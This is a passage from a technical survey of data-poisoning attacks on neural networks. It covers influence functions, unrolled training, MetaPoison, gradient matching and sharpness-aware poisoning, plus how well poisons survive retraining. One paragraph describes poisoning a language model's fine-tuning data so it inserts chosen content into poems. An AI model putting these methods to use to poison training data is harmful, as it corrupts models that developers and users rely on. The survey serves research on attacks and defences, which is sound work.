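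| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The correlation is far higher for the small network than for the large ones on MNIST. Finer comparisons are risky because each correlation is based on 40 training images and one test image. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 40 items have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so several of the lowest figures could be due to chance. Weight decay does not always help. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks had higher correlations without it. Basu and colleagues suggest that each architecture may need its own weight-decay setting.

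The formula uses the test image's gradient. If the model is already confident and correct, this gradient and all the predicted changes are close to zero, which makes the changes hard to rank. For the small network on MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, even though all had high losses. Among training images, the estimates were good for the most influential ones but poor for those at the 30th percentile, whose scores were small and close together.

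Results were worst on the larger datasets. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.11. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, picked two test images at random, and retrained for two more epochs without each of the 50 most influential training images in turn. The Pearson and Spearman correlations were below 0.15 for both test images.

They then continued training for two epochs without removing any images. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing a single training image would change the loss by 0.679 only if its influence, before division by $n$, were about 800,000. The low correlations on ImageNet may therefore be due as much to noise in the retraining as to errors in the influence estimates.

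### Was the retraining test sound?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the validation procedure may have caused much of the apparent failure. They repeated the Iris experiments 50 times with different random starting weights and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

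Epifano and colleagues changed the Iris experiment of Basu and colleagues by retraining only the last layer after removing each example and computing influence only for that layer's weights. Training the last layer alone is a convex problem regardless of the network's depth, so depth should matter less. Their result casts doubt on the trends that Basu and colleagues saw on Iris, but does not show that the formula works equally well for all the weights of a deep network. Epifano and colleagues also found that the correlation dropped sharply on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as networks grew.

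They also point out that rank correlation ignores the size of the changes, so a high correlation can also make the formula look more accurate than it is. They show two cases with a correlation of about 0.85, one with accurate predictions and the other with predictions far from the true values. They also question whether continuing from the trained weights is a fair substitute for retraining from scratch. On Iris the test loss settled smoothly after an example was removed, but on MNIST it fluctuated, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had found similar correlations with both methods, so the substitution may be harmless for some networks.

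The more fundamental problem is that the effect of removing one example scales with $1/n$, so it shrinks as the dataset grows, while the variation between training runs need not. One example makes up about 0.7% of Iris but only 0.0017% of MNIST. Extra training also shifts the test loss, and with random data order the shift differs from run to run. This affects the correlation, whereas a constant shift would not.

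Suppose the random variation between training runs is ten times as large as the differences between the true effects of removing different examples. Even a perfect estimate would then have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the measured changes. Averaging 100 runs for each removed example would raise it to about 0.7. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found this pattern for a small network, using unrolling to make the predictions. The correlation was near zero for individual runs, but a signal emerged after averaging over many seeds. Such tests take a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to check the removal of just 50 text sequences from a small language model's training set of 1,024.

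Noise cannot explain everything Basu and colleagues found. Their Iris networks trained on the full dataset at every step, which removed the randomness of data order. Each example was also a sizeable share of the data. The fall in correlation from 0.97 to 0.508 without weight decay is therefore better evidence against the formula than the ImageNet result, although it comes from a very small network.

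### What an attacker can do with the estimate

Noise is less of a problem for an attacker than for someone checking the formula, because poisoning 3% of a dataset has a much larger effect than removing one image. But a first-order estimate tends to be less accurate for larger effects. Basu and colleagues ran preliminary tests on removing groups of examples. For ResNet-18, the correlations between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. They note that earlier work found group estimates fairly accurate for linear and convex models even when the model changed substantially, so the size of the change is probably not the only cause of the low correlations.

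An attacker can tolerate considerable error in the estimated gradient, since any direction less than 90 degrees from the true gradient increases the loss if the step is small enough. The correlations do not measure how often the estimate falls within 90 degrees, because they are for removing whole examples. Neither Koh and Liang nor Basu and colleagues checked the predicted effect of altering pixels against retraining a whole network.

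Optimization also tends to make the estimate worse. If 1,000 possible changes are equally harmful and their estimates differ only by random error, the highest estimate will typically be about three standard deviations too high. An attacker adjusting thousands of pixels has far more than 1,000 options.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found that small, well-chosen changes to a test image can greatly change the influence scores of the training images. They used Inception v3 with its last layer retrained to tell roses from sunflowers, and altered only the test images. Random pixel changes left a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the old and new scores, while optimized changes of similar size left almost no correlation. Both sets of scores could be correct, but an attacker who still relied on the old ones after the change would be following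 an outdated gradient.

The ridge example has the same problem on a small scale. As the attack moves the poisoned input from 1 to 3, the error in the estimated effect of removing that point grows from 14% to 60%. The error grows because the formula treats the curvature as fixed, while a more effective poison changes it more.

Koh and Liang limited this error by retraining after each small step, with up to 100 steps per target image. This was practical because they were training a single layer. Doing the same for a whole network would take up to 100 full training runs per target.

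## Differentiating through a few training steps, 2015 to 2021

Unlike influence functions, unrolling does not assume that training has reached a minimum. The back-gradient attack applied it to poisoning in 2017. By then, researchers who used similar derivatives to tune learning rates had already had trouble with the large amount of memory needed to store a training run and with the very long products of matrices in the derivative.

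Both obstacles are visible in the formula. Suppose training takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, and let $g_t$ and $H_t$ be the slope and Hessian of the training loss at step $t$. The final weights change with a poisoned point $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial w_T}{\partial x} = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big[(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{t+1})\Big]\, \frac{\partial g_t}{\partial x}$$

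Each term in the sum is the direct effect of $x$ on one training step, carried through all the later steps by multiplying it by one matrix per step.

### Storing a training run

The slope and Hessian at each step depend on the weights at that step, so the calculation needs the weights from every step. *Reverse-mode differentiation*, the approach behind the back-gradient attack, uses them in order from the last step to the first. The simplest solution is to store them all, but for a network with ten million parameters, 10,000 steps take up 400 gigabytes. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) considered weights that take up about one gigabyte and training that lasts tens of thousands of steps, and concluded that storing the history would be unmanageable.

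*Forward-mode differentiation* updates the derivatives as training proceeds, so it needs no stored history of earlier steps. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, recommend it for adjusting hyperparameters during training. However, it stores one derivative for every pairing of a weight with an adjustable value, which makes it practical for tuning a single learning rate but not for optimizing poisoned images. With ten million weights and the three million pixel values in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the derivatives would take up about 120 terabytes.

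### Running training backwards

Maclaurin and colleagues avoided storing the weights by recovering them during the backward pass. They used gradient descent with *momentum*, which moves the weights by a running average of past gradients, the velocity $v$:

$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\,g(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\, v_{t+1}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. To undo a step, the program subtracts $\eta v_{t+1}$ from the weights, which gives $w_t$ exactly, then computes the gradient at $w_t$ and solves the first equation for $v_t$. The back-gradient attack had no velocity, so it had to use the gradient at $w_{t+1}$ instead of $w_t$.

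This procedure would recover the whole run with exact arithmetic, but on a real computer it "fails utterly". Each training step multiplies the velocity by $\gamma$, and rounding discards the last digits of the result. The backward pass divides by $\gamma$, which magnifies the rounding errors. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error grows about 38,000-fold in 100 steps, and the reversed run ends far from its true starting point.

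Maclaurin and colleagues argue that a training run is hard to reverse because training ideally takes every starting point to the same optimum, and nobody could work out from the optimum alone where the run began. This convergence to a single optimum is also what makes the implicit formula reliable.

The remedy is to store only the digits that each multiplication discards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this takes about 0.15 bits per weight per step instead of 32, a 200-fold reduction that shrinks the 400 gigabytes in the earlier example to about 2. Storing some of the weights and recomputing the rest also saves memory, and later attacks used this method.

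One of their experiments was an early form of dataset distillation. They started with ten blank images, one for each digit, and adjusted every pixel so that a model trained on these images would do well on 10,000 MNIST validation images.

Even with the memory savings, the derivatives were not always useful. When Maclaurin and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers for 50 steps, the derivative of the final loss with respect to the learning rate was informative at low rates, but at high rates it fluctuated erratically and no longer reflected the overall trend. They avoided this by starting from small learning rates and stopping once the derivative began to grow.

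### Exploding and vanishing products

The cause is the product of matrices. Along a direction in which the training loss has curvature $c$, each step multiplies the derivative by $1 - \eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The table shows the product for $\eta = 0.01$, assuming the curvature stays constant.

| Curvature | Factor per step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
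|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.01 | 2.7 | 21,000 | $1.6 \times 10^{43}$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ |

32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent numbers up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. With a curvature of −1, the product passes this limit after about 8,900 steps, and the computer records it as infinite. With a curvature of 1, the early steps have almost no influence on the final weights. In a flat direction, their influence does not fade.

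Curvature changes as a real network trains, and few directions would curve downwards for thousands of steps. Even so, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) report in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* that derivatives grew exponentially in a variety of settings.

Nonconvexity does matter here, because the product cannot grow if the loss is convex and the learning rate is small enough.

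An exploding derivative can reflect a real sensitivity rather than a computing error. Metz and colleagues (2018) give the example of a one-parameter loss with minima at 0 and about 3.6. They start training at −1.2 and vary the momentum. With low momentum, the run settles in the first minimum. With slightly more, it passes through to the second, and with more still it swings between the two before settling. The final loss therefore changes almost abruptly at certain values of the momentum, where its derivative with respect to momentum is enormous. That derivative is correct for an extremely small change in momentum but is of little use for predicting the effect of a larger one.

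A small network trained for 40 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, behaved similarly. Across 100 training runs, the learning rate varied between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1%, while all the random choices were kept fixed. The weights followed similar paths at first and then diverged, producing very different models.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the general account. The derivative of any process that repeats a step many times, such as a physics simulation or a training run, contains a product of Jacobians, the matrices that describe how the state after each step depends on the state before it. If the Jacobians' eigenvalues all have magnitudes below 1, the process is stable. If some have magnitudes above 1, small differences can grow exponentially, as in chaotic systems such as the weather. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*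 (2026) expresses this as a predictability horizon, roughly 1 divided by the fastest rate of exponential growth. With the factor of 1.01 in the table, the horizon is about 100 steps.

Metz and colleagues also tested a learned optimizer, a small network that computes the update steps for training another network. When they unrolled only a few steps, the final loss was a smooth function of the optimizer's weights. With more steps, the loss had both smooth and jagged regions. It stayed smooth along many directions in the space of those weights, and they chose the direction they plotted from ten candidates to show the instability. An attacker will not necessarily encounter exploding derivatives everywhere, but cannot easily predict where they are.

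Averaging the loss over small random changes to the optimizer's weights smoothed the curve. But in the unstable regions, the derivatives of individual runs varied so much that their average was a poor estimate of the slope. Metz and colleagues suggest estimating the slope from changes in the loss alone, without differentiating through the steps. That works less well as the number of adjustable values grows, and a poisoner may have millions. The researchers add that implicit differentiation is not a general solution either, because it requires the process to converge to a single fixed point.

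### Truncation and its price

The usual remedy is *truncation*, which differentiates through only the last $K$ steps. It stores $K$ sets of weights instead of $T$. The product also has fewer factors, so it is less likely to explode.

Truncation loses more of the derivative in directions of low curvature than in directions of high curvature. Near a minimum, the last $K$ steps contribute a fraction $1-(1-\eta c)^K$ of the full derivative along a direction of curvature $c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 100, the last step contributes the full derivative. With a curvature of 1, the last two steps contribute only 2%, and it takes about 460 steps to reach 99%.

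*Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) proved that the error from truncation shrinks exponentially with $K$ if the inner loss is strongly convex. Under further conditions, differentiating through even one step gives a direction that improves the outer objective. In experiments on hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning, truncation often did about as well as the full derivative in half the time.

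Another version of the bound covers a loss that is strongly convex only around the last $K$ steps. This version includes a factor of $2^{T-K+1}$, because each earlier step through a nonconvex region might double the derivative. For a run of 1,000 steps with $K = 2$, the factor is about $10^{300}$, which makes the bound too large to be useful in practice.

Shortening the objective as well, by measuring success a few steps ahead instead of at the end of training, causes a second loss of accuracy. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this effect for learning rates in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. Their simplest example is a bowl-shaped loss in 1,000 dimensions, much steeper in some directions than in others, with random noise in every gradient. One schedule used the learning rate and momentum that most reduced the expected loss at the next step. Its loss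 after 250 steps was 63.86, compared with 4.25 for a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250.

The greedy schedule did badly because it cut the learning rate too early. A lower rate reduces the random movement in steep directions, which lowers the loss at once, but it also nearly halts progress in the shallow directions, where most of the later improvement would have come from. The greedy schedule is optimal if either noise or uneven curvature is absent, but network training normally has both.

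Wu and colleagues then trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST. They optimized the initial learning rate and its decay exponent to minimize the training loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The decay exponent chosen for 100 steps was more than 100 times the one chosen for 20,000. When they ran both schedules for 20,000 steps, the one chosen for 100 steps ended with more than 1,000 times the training loss of the other. The differences in classification error were smaller but still noticeable. They had computed the derivatives through every step of each horizon, so the problem was the objective of minimizing the loss after only a few steps, rather than truncated derivatives.

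Truncated derivatives can point the wrong way. In another of their 2018 experiments, Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate over 10,000 training steps, starting close to the best value. They divided the run into segments and differentiated through each separately. With short segments, the summed derivatives were negatively correlated with the true derivative, and tuning made the learning rate worse. Segments of 1,000 steps or more did better. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) adds that there is no reason to expect the bias to fall steadily as segments get longer.

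For some problems, differentiating through segments works only within a narrow range of segment lengths. In their 2021 paper, Metz and colleagues tried to train the controller of a simulated four-legged robot this way. Differentiating through all 400 steps of movement never produced a useful controller. The robot learned to lunge forward and stop when the segments were short, and training failed altogether when they were long. It learned to walk at a few lengths in between.

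None of these experiments involved poisoned data, but a similar bias is likely in data poisoning. Within two steps, a poisoned image can most easily move the weights in steep directions. Training on clean data also corrects the weights fastest in those directions, so later steps soon undo the change. Movement in a shallow direction builds up more slowly and lasts longer, but a two-step calculation captures little of its effect.

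### MetaPoison

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) introduced a targeted attack using only two unrolled training steps. The attacker alters some training images so slightly that they still look normal, and leaves their correct labels unchanged. In most experiments, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, plus a small colour shift.

The attacker keeps 24 networks at different stages of training, from untrained to 23 epochs or so, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. For each network, the attacker simulates two training steps on data that include the poison. The adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ then measures how far the network is from giving the target image the attacker's label. If $w_m^{(2)}$ denotes the weights of network $m$ after the two steps, the attacker follows the gradient

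$$\nabla_{D_p}\; \frac{1}{24}\sum_{m=1}^{24} L_{adv}\big(w_m^{(2)}(D_p)\big)$$

to adjust the poisoned pixels. Each network then trains normally for one more epoch. A network that has reached the final epoch starts again from new random weights. The attacker repeats the whole cycle 60 times.

Differentiating through only two steps keeps memory use low and makes the derivative unlikely to explode. Huang and colleagues found that one step gave weaker poison, two to nine worked about equally well, and twelve was slightly better. They justify using two partly by citing the result from Shaban and colleagues that the error shrinks exponentially, which they say holds under mild conditions. The main condition is strong convexity around the final steps, which a network in the middle of training generally does not meet, so the case for two steps rests on the experiments.

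Keeping the networks at different stages of training addresses the short horizon. A poison fitted to one stage may have no effect at another, while one that pushes in the right direction at every stage can build up an effect over a full training run. Huang and colleagues saw this in a test with 10% poison. Their loss was negative when the network gave the target the attacker's label. As they improved the poison, the average loss after the two simulated steps fell from about 9 to 4 and then levelled off, so two steps were not normally enough to change the label. However, networks trained on the poison from start to finish often misclassified the target. Their error rate on the target also kept rising long after the simulated loss had stopped improving, so the two-step loss was a poor guide to the final effect.

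The attack restarts the networks from new weights because the attacker doesn't know the victim's random seed. It succeeded in 60% of attempts with restarts and 51% with the same initial weights throughout. Huang and colleagues report only 100 victim training runs for this test, so the nine-point gap could be due to chance.

The evidence for averaging over many networks is stronger. Poison made with a single network was ineffective because it fitted that network's weights at one epoch. Success rose with the number of networks and levelled off at around 24. Maclaurin and colleagues had taken a similar precaution in 2015, using a new random seed for every derivative so that their learning rates would not suit only one run.

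### Results on freshly trained networks

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with three architectures. They altered pictures of dogs to try to make the network classify a bird as a dog, or pictures of frogs to try to make it classify an aeroplane as a frog. For each pair of classes they chose ten target images, and for each target they trained six victim networks from new random weights for 200 epochs.

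With 1% of the training images (500) poisoned, the attack succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the classes. It made ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, classify the birds as dogs in 72% of cases. An earlier method, which makes poisoned images resemble the target in a network's internal features, never succeeded in this test. Overall accuracy barely changed unless the attacker poisoned 10% of the data.

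They also tracked the loss on one target bird during training, using 72 networks for each amount of poison. The loss started at about the same level in every network. Without poison, it rose to about 12. With 0.5% poison it stayed around zero, and with 5% it fell to about −6, as the small pushes accumulated in the way the design intended.

The attack needed far fewer poisoned images when the victim started from a pretrained network that the attacker also had, and about 25 were enough to succeed every time. The attacker then knows the initial weights, which removes most of the uncertainty that the 24 networks are meant to cover.

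Two unrolled steps take little memory, but repeating them for 24 networks takes a lot of computation. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (*Witches' Brew*, 2020) put the total for CIFAR-10 at about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, enough to train 44 victim networks for 200 epochs each. For ImageNet, they estimated more than 500 days on one GPU.

This kind of attack also doesn't need unrolling. In a comparison on ResNet-18 with 1% poison, MetaPoison succeeded in 42.5% of attempts, while a method by Geiping and colleagues that needs one trained network and no unrolled steps succeeded in 90%.

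### One image or ten thousand

To turn MetaPoison into an indiscriminate attack, Huang and colleagues replaced the loss on one target with the average loss on a random batch of images kept out of the training set. The resulting poison raised the error rate by only a few percentage points.

Lu and colleagues got a similar result using MetaPoison with 3% poison, again with two steps, 24 networks and 60 updates. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.95% to 92.90%, a loss of 2.05 points. Computing the poison took 108 hours. Mislabelled images, which take no computing, lowered accuracy by 0.16 points. MetaPoison did much more damage than that, but the loss in percentage points was still smaller than the percentage of data poisoned.

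Lu and colleagues say the result was weak because MetaPoison was designed as a targeted attack. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues had already changed the objective and still did only modest damage. Huang's group suggests that averaging over all the held-out images puts too many constraints on the poison. This fits their other tests, where success rates stayed in double figures when they aimed at five images at once or at many altered versions of one image.

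Clean data probably make the difference larger. An indiscriminate attacker must make the network misclassify ordinary birds, but the training set contains thousands of correctly labelled birds that counteract the poison at every epoch. A single target may have few similar examples in the training set. The clean data then do little to reverse the poison's small changes to the weights, so these can accumulate even if the attacker looks only two steps ahead.

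Targeted and indiscriminate attacks also have different measures of success. A targeted attack succeeds if it changes one prediction, which would lower accuracy on 10,000 test images by 0.01 points. The indiscriminate poison's 2.05-point loss corresponds to 205 extra mistakes, a far larger number, though the effect looks small when spread over the whole test set.

It is unclear how much of the weakness comes from unrolling only a few steps. TGDA, which Lu and colleagues describe as the limit of unrolling infinitely many steps, lowered the same ResNet-18's accuracy by more than twice as much. But TGDA also generates the poison differently and sets no explicit limit on how much the pixels can change. A direct test would vary only the number of unrolled steps in an indiscriminate attack. Huang and colleagues varied that number in a targeted attack, but tested no more than twelve steps.

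## Poisons when the victim trains again, 2019 to 2026

Whatever method an attacker uses to compute the poison gradient, the result applies to a training run that the victim will not repeat. The victim may change only the random seed, or also the training recipe or the architecture, and each change breaks an assumption in the attacker's calculation.

| What the victim changes | What the attacker's gradient took as fixed |
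|---|---|
| The seed | The initial weights, the order of the images, and the random crops and flips |
| The training recipe | The optimizer, the learning rate, the kind of augmentation (random alterations to the training images) and the number of epochs |
| The architecture | The set of weights itself, since the gradient has one entry for each weight |

A poison can survive one of these changes and fail under another, so a single figure for how well it "transfers" means little.

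### How much runs differ by seed alone

A new seed can change many individual predictions while hardly changing overall accuracy. Suppose all runs classify 9,600 of 10,000 test images correctly, and each run has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 400 right. Two runs will then differ on about 200 images, but the number of correct answers will have a standard deviation of only 10 images, or 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. With a test set 100 times larger, the standard deviation would be 0.01 points.

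*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) finds that real networks behave in much the same way. Accuracy on a particular test set varies considerably between runs, but accuracy on the whole population of images hardly varies. The paper proves that the variation on test sets follows from class-wise calibration, which collections of trained networks approximately have. For example, of all the images that about 70% of runs label as dogs, about 70% really are dogs. Each run's test accuracy then depends partly on how many uncertain images like these it happens to label correctly.

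The large version of BERT, a language model, was an exception, with real differences in quality between runs. The training recipe also affects how much runs vary. Removing augmentation produced far more variation than removing 80% of the training data, although both lowered average accuracy to a similar level.

Longer training does not make the runs agree. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports similar variation in performance on CIFAR-10 from 50 to 2,000 epochs. The effects of randomness seemed to build up during training. The starting difference can be tiny, and some experiments changed only a single random bit in the initial weights. If such a change alters a weight by one part in ten million and the difference grows by 1% per step, it will be as large as the weight after about 1,600 steps, or roughly four epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images.

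For indiscriminate attacks, the variation between seeds limits how small a drop in accuracy an experimenter can detect. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 points, and the experimenter trains $n$ networks on clean data and $n$ on poisoned data. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Back-gradient poison lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 0.09 points. With about ten runs per condition, a drop of that size equals two standard errors, but the measured difference would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Reducing that risk to one in five would take about 20 runs per condition. The 1.11-point drop from TGDA would be detectable with a single run per condition.

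A targeted attack depends on one prediction, which a new seed can easily flip. If a poison works on half of all possible victims, a success rate measured on eight victims has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

### Matching gradients on one fixed network

The attack from Geiping and colleagues uses a single trained network, which stays fixed while the attacker adjusts the poison, whereas MetaPoison averages over 24 networks and keeps restarting them.

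The most direct way to change the prediction for a target image would be to put that image into the training set with the wrong label. The attacker cannot do this, but can alter other images so that they push the weights in the same direction. Let $u$ be the gradient of the adversarial loss on the target, and let $p$ be the sum of the training gradients of the poisoned images. The attacker minimizes

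$$1 - \frac{u \cdot p}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert p \rVert}$$

This is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The method is closely related to unrolling. A training step on the poisoned images moves the weights by $-\eta p$, which changes the adversarial loss by about $-\eta\, u \cdot p$, so differentiating through a single step would optimize nearly the same objective. The method also divides by the lengths of the gradients so that only their directions matter, which helps because the lengths vary greatly during training.

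Geiping and colleagues choose training images from the class they want the network to assign to the target, and add small random changes. At each of 250 steps, they randomly shift, crop and sometimes flip the poisoned images, compute the objective, and adjust the pixels within the permitted range. They repeat this from eight random starting points and keep the set of images with the best alignment. The calculation doesn't invert a Hessian or use the clean part of the training set.

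The adversarial loss provably falls at every training step if the training gradient is less than 90 degrees from the adversarial gradient and the step is small enough. The attacker arranges this alignment at only one setting of the weights, while the victim passes through thousands of others. In a test with ResNet-18, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas on clean data it was positive early in training and then turned negative.

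An extreme case suggests why the alignment can carry over. If the attacker could change the pixels without limit, the best poison would be a copy of the target with the wrong label, because its gradient would match the adversarial gradient at every setting of the weights. A poison with small changes may work partly because it also contains some of the target's features, and not only changes fitted to one network's weights.

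### Poisons under a new seed

Geiping and colleagues tested ten randomly chosen attacks on CIFAR-10, each on eight victims trained from new random weights. They poisoned 1% of the images and changed each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255. When neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation, the attacks succeeded on all 80 victims, so a new seed alone did not stop them.

The attack also succeeded on ImageNet, in 80% of cases against a newly trained ResNet-18, with 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8 levels. The attacker used publicly available trained weights, and computing the poison took less than four hours of GPU time. Geiping and colleagues trained only one victim for each of these poisons, so the 80% figure does not separate the effect of the seed from that of the target.

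Other targeted attacks do fail when the victim trains from scratch. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested several in this setting. The feature collision attack moves the poisoned images' internal features towards those of the target, and the convex polytope attack, from 2019, surrounds the target's features with those of the poisoned images. Both assume that the victim's features will be close to the attacker's, which is reasonable if the victim fine-tunes the same network. With 500 poisoned images and changes of at most 8 levels, neither succeeded in any of 100 trials on a ResNet-18, although the attacker had also used a ResNet-18. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials.

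*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used gradient matching to attack 100 pictures of aeroplanes, trying each of the nine wrong labels. Each of the 900 attacks poisoned 1% of the training data and was tested on eight ResNet-18 victims. The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but unevenly, with 58.67% of them succeeding on all eight victims and 17.44% on fewer than 40% of the victims.

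Most of the variation must come from the choice of target and label, because chance differences between seeds alone cannot produce this pattern. If every attack had the same 78.94% chance on each victim, only about 15% of attacks would succeed all eight times and about 1% would have a success rate below 40%. For many targets the seed hardly matters, because the attack works on nearly every victim.

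To find out which targets are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 epochs and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly. This score was averaged over all networks and epochs, so it also reflects how early and how steadily the networks learned the image. Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each class. For aeroplanes, the success rate was 47.28% on the high-scoring images and 93.83% on the low-scoring ones.

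Part of this gap may be trivial, because a clean network already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and label. The score was also a poor guide on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it had too few images per class. Still, the results on CIFAR-10 fit the earlier suggestion that clean data protect ordinary images better than unusual ones.

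Language models have had less testing of this kind. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean fine-tuning examples to make a model mention a chosen thing, such as a particular year or country, when asked to write a poem. Another language model wrote the poisoned examples without using a poison gradient. Sun and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three seeds on three models. When they averaged over four types of inserted content, the standard deviation of the success rate was at most 5.6 percentage points.

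Individual settings varied more. When the aim was to make Gemma-2-9B insert a particular person's name, the average was 63.7%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. The seeds changed which examples went into the training data, so these standard deviations reflect more than the randomness of training. Each is also based on only three runs, which makes it a rough estimate at best.

### Planning for the worst nearby model

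In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed a method for uncertainty about retraining. It aims for a poison that works even on the model least favorable to the attacker among all those that fit the poisoned data well. This is the pessimistic convention for bilevel problems with several inner solutions.

Nobody can search the whole set, so He and colleagues search a small region around one trained model $w^*$:

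$$\min_{D_p}\; \max_{\lVert v \rVert \le \rho}\; L_{adv}(w^* + v)$$

The vector $v$ is a change to the weights, and its length is at most $\rho = 0.05$. The attack approximates the worst such change with a single step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the adversarial loss fastest. It then runs gradient matching as before, but uses the adversarial gradient at the shifted weights. This adds little computation.

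The search region is very small. For a network with ten million parameters, a vector of length 0.05 changes each weight by about 0.000016 on average. Training from another seed would normally end much further away than that, so the search does not cover the models that the victim is likely to reach. Experiments would have to show whether it helps anyway.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the method raised the success rate on newly trained ResNet-18 victims from 72.9% to 80.1% for changes of up to 16 levels, and from 35.4% to 48.4% for changes of up to 8 levels. It also worked with a radius of $\rho = 0.1$, but at $\rho = 0.5$ the attack was weaker than ordinary gradient matching.

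He and colleagues then changed the victim's recipe or architecture while keeping the attacker's ResNet-18. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Victim | Gradient matching | With the worst-case search |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 80.2 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-18, Cutout | 82.4 | 90.3 |
| ResNet-18, Mixup | 58.4 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-18, SAM | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.5 | 75.2 |
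| VGG11 | 42.9 | 47.6 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | 36.2 | 41.5 |

SGD is gradient descent on small batches of data. Cutout hides part of each training image, Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and SAM is an optimizer that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the training loss much.

The worst-case search adds about 5 to 8 points in every row. It helps no more after a change of recipe or architecture than after a change of seed alone. Both versions of the attack keep about 59% of their ResNet-18 success on VGG11 and about 94% on MobileNetV2. The search seems to make the poison stronger everywhere but no less dependent on the attacker's architecture.

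Averaging over several models also helps, but takes more computation. When He and colleagues combined their method with an ensemble of eight models, the success rate rose from 80.0% to 87.1%, but computing the poison took 1,563 seconds instead of 157.

### Changed training recipes

Data augmentation weakens a poison most when the attacker ignores it. In tests by Geiping and colleagues, the success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when only the victim augmented the images. When the attacker also applied random shifts, crops and flips while computing the poison, the success rate against such a victim was 91.25%. Most of the drop therefore came from leaving augmentation, a standard part of training, out of the attacker's calculation. The attacker did not need to know which random crops the victim would draw.

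Schwarzschild and colleagues found similar drops in the success rates of older attacks. They reproduced each attack in its original setting, then changed one part at a time. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in its original setting, which used the Adam optimizer and no augmentation, but in only 51% with SGD, augmentation and normalized pixel values. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 88% to 12% (the paper's main text gives 19%).

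They say that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but their figures support this for only one of the two attacks, convex polytope. When the victim trained with augmentation, normalization and Adam, that attack succeeded in 37% of trials, more often than with SGD. Feature collision succeeded in 42%, slightly less often than with SGD. He and colleagues' figures show that changing the optimizer does not weaken gradient matching. Mixup is the only training recipe in their table that clearly does.

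Longer training can weaken a poison. He and colleagues found a lower success rate for gradient matching than Geiping and colleagues did, and they attribute the difference to training their CIFAR-10 victims for 160 epochs instead of 40. When they compared the two lengths directly, the attack succeeded less often at 160 epochs. Xu and colleagues also used 40 epochs, so their average of 78.94% may be too high for victims who train for longer.

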